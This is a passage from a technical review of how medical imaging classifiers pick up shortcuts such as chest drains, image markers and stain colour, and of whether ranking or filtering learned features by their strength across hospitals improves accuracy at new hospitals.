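CORAL and whitening left almost no hospital signal detectable from the neighbours, yet both gave a lower AUC than plain subtraction, and CORAL's was lower than with no adjustment. The gain from subtraction is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.0015 to 0.0157. Subtraction raised the AUC at four hospitals and lowered it at the fifth. With a simpler classifier, which used max pooling to combine the patches, the gain was 0.0081 and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With another classifier, ACMIL, there was no gain. When a single AUC was computed from all the slides pooled together, none of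 the classifiers clearly improved and one appeared to get worse.

The small effect is less surprising because a constant offset does not change a feature's strength. Ranking slide averages by strength would give the same order before and after removing the offset, although accuracy in naming the hospital fell by 20 percentage points. Adding a constant to all of one hospital's scores also does not change the AUC computed within that hospital. In the study's full model, replacing the left-out hospital's average with the average of the four training hospitals lowered the AUC by only 0.0019.

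Subtracting each hospital's average can even introduce a difference between hospitals. At one of the five, 49% of slides were malignant, compared with 29% at another. If a feature is 1 unit higher in malignant slides, this difference in malignancy rates makes its average 0.20 higher at the first hospital. Subtracting the averages then makes the feature 0.20 lower in malignant slides at the first hospital than at the second, even if its values were originally the same at both.

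Such adjustments could not fix every error. The researchers examined cells that the model had called malignant in normal slides from two of the hospitals. They traced these errors to normal tissue whose structure resembled tumour, and found no removable scanner difference that explained them.

### Retraining the foundation model

Better results have come from changing the foundation model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten models further training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In one model, Phikon-v2, lymph node patches from five hospitals grouped by hospital before the extra training and by whether they contained tumour afterwards. None of the five hospitals had contributed images to that training.

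The average score on 63 slide-level tasks also rose, from 54.9 to 56.6, with gains for all ten models, and the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher robustness index for every retrained model, by 0.048 to 0.366. But on one dataset, a measure of how well neighbours predict the tissue class fell slightly for all of them. Filiot and colleagues work mainly at Waiv, a company that released two of the retrained models, so independent replication would be valuable.

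These results are evidence against the view that hospital signal is harmless or that reducing it must lower accuracy. They are weaker evidence about filtering, because extra training can strengthen the signs of disease while weakening the signs of the scanner, whereas a filter can only remove existing signal. The task averages also do not show how a classifier trained at one hospital performs at another.

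### Keeping only what datasets share

Another approach is to look for features shared by networks trained on different datasets. In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) did this for segmentation, in which a network outlines structures in an image instead of giving a diagnosis. They trained the same type of network separately on brain MRI from adults with glioma (a brain tumour), children with glioma, patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa, and healthy adults. They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each network and matched latents between the autoencoders. Two latents counted as shared if they were each other's best match in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in each.

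The adult glioma network shared 58.9% of its latents with the children's network, 43.2% with the sub-Saharan network and 36.1% with the healthy-brain network. The latents shared by every pair of datasets mostly represented anatomy, background and boundaries. When Ahmed and colleagues raised or lowered these shared latents, the tumour outlines changed about as little as when they altered random latents. Altering latents specific to the adult network affected adult scans strongly and the other scans more weakly.

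Taken at face value, this result suggests that developers who keep only features found everywhere may be left with features that matter little for the disease, but the comparison is biased against shared latents. A latent shared by every pair has to match one in the healthy-brain network, which had no tumours to learn from, so tumour latents were unlikely to qualify. Ahmed and colleagues also did not measure whether latents kept the same discriminative strength at two hospitals, which is different from sharing a direction in two networks.

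A feature can be real even if it needs different treatment in a new dataset. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the adult network to children's scans, it marked too much oedema, the swelling around a tumour. Turning down its oedema latents raised the overlap between its oedema outlines and the correct ones from 39.4% to 74.2%. Swelling is a real effect of the disease, so removing those latents as unstable would have discarded a feature that needed recalibration. Ahmed and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and scored them against known outlines, which a hospital using the network on new patients would not have.

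### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies ranks learned features by how strongly they indicate the disease at several hospitals, removes those that become much weaker indicators, and then tests the classifier at an additional hospital. Leo and colleagues came closest by filtering hand-designed measurements, but they removed measurements whose values varied in non-cancerous tissue, regardless of any change in how strongly those measurements indicated the disease.

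The following claims therefore have no direct support from this work:

- Removing learned features with unstable strength improves accuracy at a new hospital.
- It does so by more than removing the same number of features at random.
- It works better than removing features that reveal the hospital.

One experiment could test all three. It would use a single set of latents and at least four hospitals: one to train the classifier, two to measure strength, and one for the final test. The researchers would remove the same number of latents by each rule, retrain the last layer each time, and repeat the procedure with each hospital as the final test site. Most latents are weak, so removing a random selection has little effect on the classifier, while features like C are strong at the validation hospital. For a fair comparison, the random set should therefore have about the same validation strengths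 as the set the filter removes.

A filter that works may still lower accuracy at the hospitals used for development, because C predicts disease at its own hospital. A developer who judged the filter by accuracy at those hospitals would then reject it.

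## How can a spurious feature keep its strength at every hospital?

Feature B in the constructed table responds to chest drains, which doctors insert between the ribs to let out the air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Drains therefore tend to appear in images of patients with pneumothorax at any hospital that uses them. Suppose a drain is visible in 85% of pneumothorax images at the validation hospital and 80% at the held-out hospital, and in 5% of the other images at both. The difference in frequency, g, is then 0.80 at the validation hospital and 0.75 at the held-out hospital, so B's strengths are 1.6 and 1.5.

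B ranks second of the eight features by minimum strength, but patients whose lung has just collapsed have no drain yet. B's average value is the same in their images as in images of healthy people without a drain. Since 5% of patients without pneumothorax have a drain for some other reason, B's average is 0.1 lower in untreated patients than in patients without the disease. A classifier using B alone would be slightly worse than guessing at finding the untreated patients, who most need treatment.

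### Drains in trained classifiers

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without drains. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference because 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain. The network did worse on the more dangerous cases, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and one treated with a drain is usually harmless.

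In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) trained another network on NIH images. It scored 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without. They used the same healthy patients in both comparisons, so differences among the healthy images cannot explain the gap.

The advantage from drains can also carry over to a new hospital. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, taken at a university hospital in Munich. For one-sided pneumothorax, an algorithm trained only on NIH images had an AUC of 0.767 when the patient had a drain and 0.601 when the patient had none. Pneumothorax size does not explain this difference, since 28% of the pneumothoraces with a drain and 32% of those without were wider than 2 cm. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for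 external validation* reports the same pattern for CheXNet, a widely copied network also trained on NIH images.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on X-rays and medical text, and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain, so all the images in a group were supposed to match on whether they showed a drain, and a feature that detects drains could not help identify pneumothorax within either group. A small gap in this test therefore doesn't rule out reliance on drains. The drain labels for images without pneumothorax, which came from another network, were also unreliable. Three of the five images that the researchers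 checked by eye had a drain despite a label of "no drain".

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the NIH images and on CheXpert, the Stanford dataset. In both datasets, the classifiers gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains. Their counts for CheXpert and the counts from Munich give an idea of how much g varies between real hospitals.

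| Patients | Drain, with pneumothorax | Drain, without pneumothorax | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich (pneumothorax on one side) | 74.9% | 12.7% | 0.62 |
| CheXpert, men | 50.5% | 23.0% | 0.28 |
| CheXpert, women | 50.2% | 14.7% | 0.36 |

With these frequencies, a feature as sensitive to drains as B (c = 2) would have a strength of about 1.2 in Munich and 0.6 to 0.7 at Stanford. This drop is larger than B's in the constructed table and would put the feature just below D, the real feature with a strength of 0.8. The feature would still rank well above weak features such as E and F, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep it. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose their images, because patients who have to lie down for an X-ray are more likely to have tubes. Counts can differ even within one dataset. Olesen and colleagues put the share of NIH pneumothorax images with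 drains at 43% for women and 50% for men, far below the 80% in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled.

### Markers and posture in COVID-19 images

One classifier can use both a shortcut that fails at a new hospital and another that still works there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays from two datasets:

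- The first combined 408 images of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 NIH images of patients without it.
- The second combined 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 images of patients without it from one hospital in that region.

In both datasets, the positive and negative images came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their performance on the second. The images in the second dataset all came from one region of Spain, yet networks trained on them also scored high on their own test images and low on the first dataset.

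DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did not transfer any better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients might have had no visible signs of infection. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

They then tested whether the networks relied on the left and right markers, which differed in style between the sources. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The swap divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image (a fall of 5.63 in log odds) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative image (a rise of 13.85). Both changes were much larger than random patches usually produced. These figures come from one pair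 of images, so they show that a marker can have a very large effect but do not give its average effect.

Posture also affected the prediction. In the first dataset, the shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the image in COVID-19 patients and to sit slightly lower in the others. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of one negative image raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700.

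Unlike the markers, the difference in posture also appeared in the Spanish dataset, so a network that used it could get some answers right there without detecting any sign of infection. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front or back, in images from the other dataset. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That conclusion is partly a judgement, because they did not measure how much of the remaining external performance came from posture, sex or projection. Their maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs as well.

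### Recurring attention to annotations

A network can focus on text in the corner of X-rays from more than one dataset. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. Its 144 attention heads determine how much weight each patch receives. One head focused far more sharply than the rest, often on the top-left corner of the image.

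Muhumuza and Kalenzi counted an image as affected if the head's average attention to the nine patches in that corner was more than twice its average attention to the 36 patches in the centre. They found 123 affected images out of 200 from the online COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues also used, and 158 out of 200 from the NIH. To check whether the annotations were responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corners of the COVID-19 images with texture from the surrounding area. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in affected images and did not rise in the others.

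This shows that the head's behaviour recurs, but attention does not measure discriminative strength. If a hospital's name appears on 79% of diseased images and 79% of healthy ones, g is 0, and a feature that detects the name cannot separate the two groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not measure whether the head's attention differed between diseased and healthy images in either dataset. They also found the head in a network trained on everyday photographs, before any training on X-rays, so it had not learned the behaviour from a link between annotations and disease.

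It is also unclear whether the behaviour affects diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, the predicted label changed for 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information about annotations, but the result would look the same if the classifier made little use of annotations.

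### Why hospitals share shortcuts

Shortcuts shared across hospitals often come from treatment, clinical workflow, equipment, labelling methods and demographic associations. Chest drains are an example of a shortcut from treatment, and the link between Alzheimer's drugs and latents in *GeoSAE* may be another.

Clinical workflow covers how staff handle patients before and during imaging. For example, staff often attach electrocardiogram (ECG) cables to patients whose hearts need monitoring. Olesen and colleagues looked for these cables in images used to test an atelectasis classifier. In the groups of images where the classifier did best, cables appeared in 99% of the images with atelectasis and 10% of those without. Where it did worst, cables appeared in 50% of the images with atelectasis and 95% of those without. The classifier therefore seems to use cables as a sign of atelectasis, although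 the researchers labelled only 100 images in each group and are not radiologists. Since many hospitals monitor their sicker patients this way, the association could easily recur elsewhere.

Equipment can cause a shared shortcut when hospitals own similar machines and use them for similar patients. PadChest, the Spanish dataset that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' second set of negative images, contains X-rays from two makes of machine. Pedersen and colleagues found that 90% of its pneumothorax images came from a Philips machine, compared with 50% of its images without pneumothorax, so g for the Philips machine is 0.40. For an enlarged heart, the figures are 51% and 50%, so g is close to 0. A second hospital with the same machines would have the same pneumothorax shortcut only if it also divided its patients between them in a similar way.

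Labelling methods can make an association stronger than it would be if someone checked each image. The NIH labels came from software that searched radiology reports. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), they include positive labels on images taken after treatment. In these images, the drain may still be in place when little or no air remains around the lung. If two hospitals use the same software, they may share this error, and a classifier that only detects drains will then appear to transfer well.

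Better labels may reduce the problem. Rueckel and colleagues trained a later algorithm on images in which people had outlined every pneumothorax, without using any positive labels from reports. In Munich, its AUC was 0.892 with drains and 0.831 without, a much smaller gap than the earlier algorithm's 0.767 and 0.601. But the later algorithm's other training images were also different, and some came from the Munich hospital, so the outlines may not account for the whole improvement.

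Demographic associations are harder to judge. If a disease is more common in men at every hospital, a feature that responds to male anatomy will keep some strength everywhere. This feature is spurious in the sense used here because the disease does not produce male anatomy, although a doctor may reasonably consider a patient's sex. Sex can also be linked to other shortcuts, such as chest drains. In CheXpert, Olesen and colleagues found that the pneumothorax classifier's AUC differed significantly between men and women, but not when they selected test images so that drains were equally common in both groups.

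### Why further testing may not help

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that some shortcuts can survive any number of external tests. They give patient positioning as a possible example, with one hypothetical classifier that detects the disease and another that detects only posture.

1. In every population available for testing, posture and the signs of disease match the label equally well, patient by patient.
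2. The two classifiers therefore make the same prediction for every patient.
3. A validation result depends only on the predictions and the true outcomes, so both classifiers get the same result.
4. No check based on these results can tell the classifiers apart.

Testing on another population reveals the shortcut only if posture and disease don't go together there, because the second classifier then makes more errors. Otherwise, the two classifiers again produce identical results. Oh and Jin assume that posture and disease go together in every population researchers can reach, so testing on those populations cannot reveal the shortcut.

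Researchers could tell the two classifiers apart using a patient who has the disease but is positioned like a healthy person, because the classifiers would disagree. By assumption, no such patient appears in the data, however much researchers collect. They would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a place where they have independent reason to think the link between disease and position fails. Oh and Jin suggest a ward that images everyone, sick or healthy, in the same position.

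The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is very strong, and drains don't satisfy it. In Munich, a quarter of patients with pneumothorax on one side had no drain, and about one in eight patients without pneumothorax had one. So the data include many patients for whom a drain detector and a real pneumothorax detector should disagree. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the shortcut by looking at such patients.

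The ranking can still miss it, because it reduces all the patients at a hospital to one strength per feature. A real feature with strengths of 1.6 and 1.5 would look the same as B in the constructed table, even if the two features had very different values in many patients. So Oh and Jin's argument applies to the ranking under a much weaker condition, because two features only need equal strengths at each hospital and don't have to agree on individual patients.

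### When a more varied set of hospitals helps

Using more varied hospitals helps when the link between the shortcut and the disease breaks at some of them. That happened with the markers in the COVID-19 images, whose style did not indicate the disease in the same way in the second dataset. Variety helps less with drains. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* claims that combining the NIH images with CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR mitigated the bias from chest tubes. But in Olesen and colleagues' samples, about half of the pneumothorax patients had drains in both CheXpert and the NIH data. Drains were also much more common with pneumothorax than without it in CheXpert, so a network trained on the combined images could still use them to predict the label. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise warns that adding data does not necessarily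 prevent shortcut learning.

Under the earlier formula, a constant g leaves every feature's strength unchanged, so adding hospitals helps only if g differs enough at one of them. For a feature with c = 2, and with 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients at each hospital, g would have to change by at least about 0.2 for the drop in strength to be distinguishable from sampling error.

The change would be much larger at an emergency department that takes its X-rays before treatment. If none of its pneumothorax patients had a drain and 5% of its other patients did, g would be −0.05 and B's strength would fall to −0.1. A ward where every patient has a drain after chest surgery would also reveal that B is spurious, because g there would be 0.

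A developer who doesn't suspect drains might, by luck, include a hospital that images its patients before treatment. If one hospital in ten does this, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 41% of the time, and it would take 22 hospitals to raise the chance to 90%. The chance may be lower in practice, because hospitals that share data often resemble one another. The developer would also have to rank features by their minimum strength across hospitals, because if B had a strength of 1.5 at 21 hospitals and −0.1 at one, its mean would still be 1.43.

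The variety can also come from within one hospital. Rueckel and colleagues used only the Munich images to compare patients who had pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. In some of these comparisons, algorithms trained on public data without outlines could not distinguish the two groups. One hospital with images from before and after treatment can therefore be more useful for exposing a feature like B than ten hospitals that supply only images taken after treatment.

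## How can a real feature lose its strength at another hospital?

A feature that detects the disease itself can fail the comparison between hospitals because it loses strength when the second hospital has different patients, labels or images. A spurious feature, such as a chest-drain detector, can also pass the comparison.

Part of the drop in any top-ranked feature's strength is regression to the mean. The rest occurs because the feature's averages in diseased and healthy images are closer together at the other hospital, or because its values are more spread out. The table gives four invented examples of how feature D, the real feature with a strength of 0.8, could lose about half its strength.

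| Change at the second hospital | Diseased average | Healthy average | Spread | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Milder disease raises the feature half as much | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Half of the comparison patients have another illness that raises the feature by 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| Half of the images labelled "diseased" show no disease | 0.4 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
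| Noisier images double the spread | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |

The feature's strength is nearly the same in all four cases, and a shortcut whose g fell by half would look the same. But the cases need different remedies. Correcting the images can restore the lost strength only when the images are noisy, because then the disease is unchanged but the feature measures it poorly. With milder disease, different comparison patients or looser labels, the feature still measures what it always did.

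### Different patients and different labels

A large pneumothorax leaves a wide dark band of air beside the lung, while a small one may show only as a thin strip near the top. A feature that responds to the width of the band will be weaker at a hospital that catches most cases early.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) report in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that disease stage differs among the three training hospitals of Camelyon17-WILDS. Most patients at two of the hospitals have stage pN1 breast cancer, while nearly half of those at the third have the later stage pN2. The stage reflects the size and number of tumours in a patient's lymph nodes, and Gao and colleagues say it is correlated with other visible features of the tumour. They also warn that some ways of altering training images lose useful information by distorting the shape of the cells.

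A latent that responds to the look of advanced tumours could therefore be real at all three hospitals but strong at the third and weaker at the other two. The size of the effect is uncertain because each label covers only a small patch of tissue, and a patch of tumour from a pN1 patient may look much like one from a pN2 patient.

A feature's strength depends on the comparison patients as well as the diseased ones. Pneumonia fills part of the lung with fluid, which looks white on an X-ray, but heart failure can also cause fluid in the lungs. If one hospital's comparison images come from routine check-ups and another's come from intensive care, a feature that responds to white areas will separate pneumonia from the rest much better at the first hospital. The earlier formula, a + c·g, applies here with heart failure in place of the acquisition condition. In the table's example, a is 0.8, c is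 0.8, and the other illness affects none of the diseased patients and half of the comparison patients, so g is −0.5 and the difference in averages falls to 0.4. To check for this, a developer can remeasure the strength at both hospitals using only comparison patients with clear lungs. If the drop disappears, the comparison group caused it.

Labelling errors can weaken a real feature even if the patients are the same. Suppose a fraction u of the images labelled "diseased" show no disease, and a fraction v of those labelled "healthy" do show it. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, the difference between the feature's averages in the two groups shrinks to (1 − u − v) times its true size. In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai labelled more loosely than the other hospitals, so its u was probably higher. Some NIH images still carry the label "pneumothorax" after treatment, which weakens a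 feature that detects air but not one that detects the drain. A filter applied to such labels could therefore keep the shortcut and discard the real sign.

### Failures of measurement

Low resolution can hide a sign that is still present in the patient. Tiny specks of calcium on a mammogram can be an early sign of breast cancer. Suppose a speck fills one pixel at the first hospital, and the second hospital saves its images with pixels four times as wide. Each wider pixel averages the area of 16 smaller ones, so the speck's contrast with its surroundings falls to a sixteenth. The averaging reduces random noise too, but only to a quarter. The speck's contrast relative to the noise therefore falls to a quarter, and a feature that detects the speck will be weaker even though the patients have the same disease.

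Changes in stain or scanner can also weaken a sparse autoencoder's latents through the ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a constant to a plain weighted sum does not affect its strength, but adding one before the ReLU step can. For example, a latent might respond to large, dark cell nuclei. Before the ReLU step, its values are normally distributed with a spread of 1 and an average of 1 in tumour patches and 0 in normal patches. A paler stain at the second hospital then lowers every value by 2. The difference between the averages is still 1, so the strength before the ReLU step is unchanged. But 84% of the tumour values and 98% of the normal ones are now negative and become zero, so the strength after the ReLU step falls from 0.93 to 0.39. Measuring strength both before and after the ReLU step would reveal this problem.

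### Correcting the colours in Camelyon17

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, tested how much of the drop at an unseen hospital comes from colour. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, from scratch on 60,000 patches from the three training hospitals and tested it on 20,000 patches from a held-out one. They then repeated this after standardising the patches' colours with Macenko normalisation, a common method for stained tissue.

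The method relies on a physical law: on a logarithmic scale, the light that a dye absorbs is proportional to the amount of dye. For each pixel,

optical density = W × C

where W holds the colours of the two dyes and C the amount of each. The program estimates W for each image, works out C, and redraws the image with the same amounts of dye but standard dye colours. Aguilar and colleagues took the standard colours from a single training patch, so they needed no data from the held-out hospital to set the method up.

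They also tried three other treatments. The first rescaled each image's red, green and blue channels to a standard average and spread, without estimating any dye colours. The second randomly varied the colours of the training images. The third, a control, applied the same randomly chosen colour change to every image from every hospital. The AUCs below are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs given for the held-out hospital.

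| Treatment of the images | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.754 ± 0.059 |
| Stain normalisation | 0.996 | 0.984 ± 0.001 |
| Rescaled channels | 0.997 | 0.987 ± 0.002 |
| Random colours in training | 0.995 | 0.969 ± 0.005 |
| One fixed colour change | 0.998 | 0.631 ± 0.074 |

Before normalisation, 29% of the held-out hospital's patches had an average colour within the range that covers 95% of training patches. Normalisation raised this share to 95%.

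The patients, labels and cancer stages at the held-out hospital were the same in every row, so they cannot explain why the AUC rose from 0.754 to 0.984. Most of the original loss must have involved colour. After normalisation, the held-out AUC is only 0.012 below the internal one, so stage and other factors can have had little effect at this hospital. The standard deviations are small, but they measure variation between training runs. Camelyon17-WILDS has only ten slides per hospital, so the result for other patients is less certain than ± 0.001.

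The recovery does not show which features had lost strength. The first network may have learned real signs of tumour, such as the size and darkness of nuclei, but measured them badly under the new stain. Or it may have used tint as a shortcut, since Gao and colleagues report that stain colour is spuriously correlated with the label in the training data. Normalisation would help in both cases, by restoring the measurements or removing the tint. Each AUC also measures the performance of a whole network, and Aguilar and colleagues trained a separate network for each treatment, so there is no single set of features to compare before and after.

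A clearer test would use a fixed network. A developer could train it on images from the original hospitals, then measure every latent's strength on the held-out hospital's patches with and without colour correction. When the colours match those in training, a latent that detects nuclei should regain its strength, while one that detects tint should stay weak because the correction removes the differences in tint between patches. A real feature that is weak because of milder disease would also stay weak, so recovery would be more informative than continued weakness.

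### What discarding a feature costs

A feature that has lost half its strength may still be useful. Suppose a classifier uses two features, each with a strength of 0.8 at the training hospital. They are independent within the diseased and healthy groups, and the classifier gives them equal weight. If the second feature's strength falls to x at a new hospital while the first's stays at 0.8, the strength of their sum is (0.8 + x)/√2.

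If x is 0.4, the sum has a strength of 0.85 and an AUC of 0.73, slightly better than the 0.71 of the stable feature alone. If x is 0.1, the sum's AUC is 0.67, and the classifier would do better without the second feature. The second feature helps only when x is above about 0.33, so a rule that discarded every feature that had lost half its strength would slightly lower the AUC here.

Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about training. They distinguish hospital-dependent features that predict the label everywhere, such as those linked to cancer stage, from those that do not, such as stain colour. Methods that try to remove every difference between hospitals lose both kinds. Gao and colleagues instead randomly varied only the stain colours during training, and reached 90.5% accuracy at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, compared with 75.3% for the best earlier result. This is good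 evidence for varying the stain, but weaker evidence that the stage-related features contributed, because the gain could come entirely from handling colour better.

### Do causal predictors transfer better?

The most extensive test of a related question used tables of data rather than images. *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only causes of the outcome with models that used every available variable. It covered 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with several domains, which are comparable to hospitals. The models with all the variables were more accurate in every task, both in the domain they were trained on and in new ones. Nastl and Hardt add in the preprint's abstract that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy in new domains. Special methods for causal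 learning did no better than ordinary models given the same causal variables, and the findings held up when the researchers allowed for having misclassified some variables.

The result is evidence against assuming that a smaller, more causal set of features will transfer better. It is weaker evidence about medical images because latents, unlike the columns of a table, don't come with known meanings that let a person sort them into causes and non-causes. Nastl and Hardt also counted a variable as causal only if it influences the outcome, so their rule would class a collapsed lung's appearance on the X-ray as non-causal, along with the drain.

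*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to the study, argues that models with all the variables had an advantage because many non-causal variables were stable across domains. It also points out that several causal variables' relationships with the outcome changed between domains, and that Nastl and Hardt had not checked for this before choosing them. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions behind causal generalisation failed in these data, but does not properly test what happens when they hold. That is a fair objection to a general verdict on causal methods, but it is of little help to developers, because they can't be sure that the assumptions hold either.

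### Adapting unstable features

A developer may be able to keep an unstable feature and change how the classifier uses it. If the second feature in the two-feature example reversed to −0.8 at the new hospital, flipping its sign would make it as useful as before. The developer could retrain the last layer on labelled images from that hospital. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to adjust the classifier without new labels.

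1. At the training hospitals, learn a classifier from stable features, meaning features for which a given value implies the same probability of disease at every hospital. Learn a separate set of unstable features.
2. At the new hospital, use the stable classifier to give every image a provisional label.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its output for the errors in the provisional labels.
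5. Combine the two classifiers by adding their log odds of disease and subtracting the log odds of the overall disease rate.

The correction in step 4 is

P(disease) = (P(provisional label is positive) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where both probabilities are for an image with given unstable features, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of healthy and diseased images that get the right provisional label. The stable classifier's own probabilities are enough to estimate ε₀ and ε₁, provided that they are accurate. For example, if the provisional labels are right 75% of the time in both groups, and 70% of images with a certain tint get a positive one, the corrected probability of disease for that tint is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.9. A mediocre stable classifier can therefore train a better one.

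The proof requires the stable features to carry some information about the disease at the new hospital, and to be independent of the unstable features among diseased patients and among healthy ones. Disease stage can violate the independence requirement, because advanced disease may raise both kinds of feature in the same patients. A change in the disease rate can violate the stability requirement, as it did for invariant risk minimisation. The method also does not separate real features from spurious ones. If drains predict pneumothorax at the new hospital, the method will learn to use them there, and the classifier may still miss untreated patients.

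Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits like those in "Invariant Risk Minimization", where the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. An ordinary network reached 27.9% accuracy and their stable classifier reached 70.6%. Adaptation raised this to 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled test data. But they chose the training settings using labelled images from the test environment, which a developer without new labels could not do. In a simpler simulation, they chose the settings using a separate validation environment, and adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.2%. In another simulation, the features broke the independence condition, but adaptation still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, so the method may tolerate some violations.

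On Camelyon17-WILDS, adaptation made almost no difference. At the unseen hospital, the ordinary network and invariant risk minimisation both scored 90.2%, and the adapted classifier scored 90.3%. Eastwood and colleagues explain that their method can help only where relying on stable features is an advantage, and here it was not. The ordinary network's score is more surprising, since an earlier study with a similar set-up had reported about 70%. Eastwood and colleagues gained the 20 points by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, and by stopping training early. They did not normalise the stain, so some features must still have predicted tumour at the unseen hospital well enough for a differently trained network to use them.

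## What further evidence can show that a feature is real?

A chest-drain detector like B can pass the comparison between hospitals, and a real feature like D can fail it, so researchers also need other tests. Each one checks something narrower than whether the feature is real.

### Holding the shortcut fixed

Stratification means dividing patients by the suspected shortcut and measuring the feature separately in each group. The table below is a made-up example using B's validation hospital, where 85 of 100 patients with pneumothorax and 5 of 100 patients without it have a drain. The example also includes a mixed feature, M, which responds to the disease as much as D does and to drains half as much as B does. The last three columns give the difference between the feature's averages in patients with and without pneumothorax.

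| Patients compared | With pneumothorax | Without | B | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Drain visible | 85 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No drain | 15 | 95 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

B and M look the same across all patients. When the comparison includes only patients who all have a drain, or only patients who all lack one, B no longer separates those with the disease from those without it, while M still separates them, but only to the extent that it responds to the disease itself.

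Estimates of D's strength are less precise when patients with and without a drain are analyzed separately. With a spread of 1, the standard error is about 0.15 over all patients, but 0.28 among those without a drain and 0.46 among those with one. The error is largest among patients with a drain because only five of them don't have pneumothorax.

Even a modest number of errors in the drain labels can make B look like a better feature than D. Suppose the labels miss one drain in five. The "no drain" group then contains 32 patients with pneumothorax, 17 of whom actually have a drain, and 96 patients without pneumothorax, one of whom has a drain. B's difference in that group is about 1.0 instead of 0.

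A real feature can also weaken when patients with and without a drain are examined separately. Patients without a drain may have smaller pneumothoraces, and a drain can still be in place after the lung has re-expanded. So a feature that stays as strong in both groups gives clearer evidence than one that weakens in either.

Passing this test shows that drains do not explain the feature's strength. It does not rule out the portable machine as an explanation unless the researcher also divides the patients by machine. Dividing them by ten yes-or-no shortcuts would make 1,024 groups, most of them empty.

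Testing at a well-chosen hospital can also show whether a feature depends on drains, even without drain labels. At an emergency department that takes X-rays before treatment, a researcher can predict that B will lose its strength and D will keep it. If a feature stays strong there, drains do not explain its strength. The portable machine could still explain it if the department also reserves the machine for its sickest patients, so the choice of hospital tests only one specific alternative explanation.

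### Editing the image

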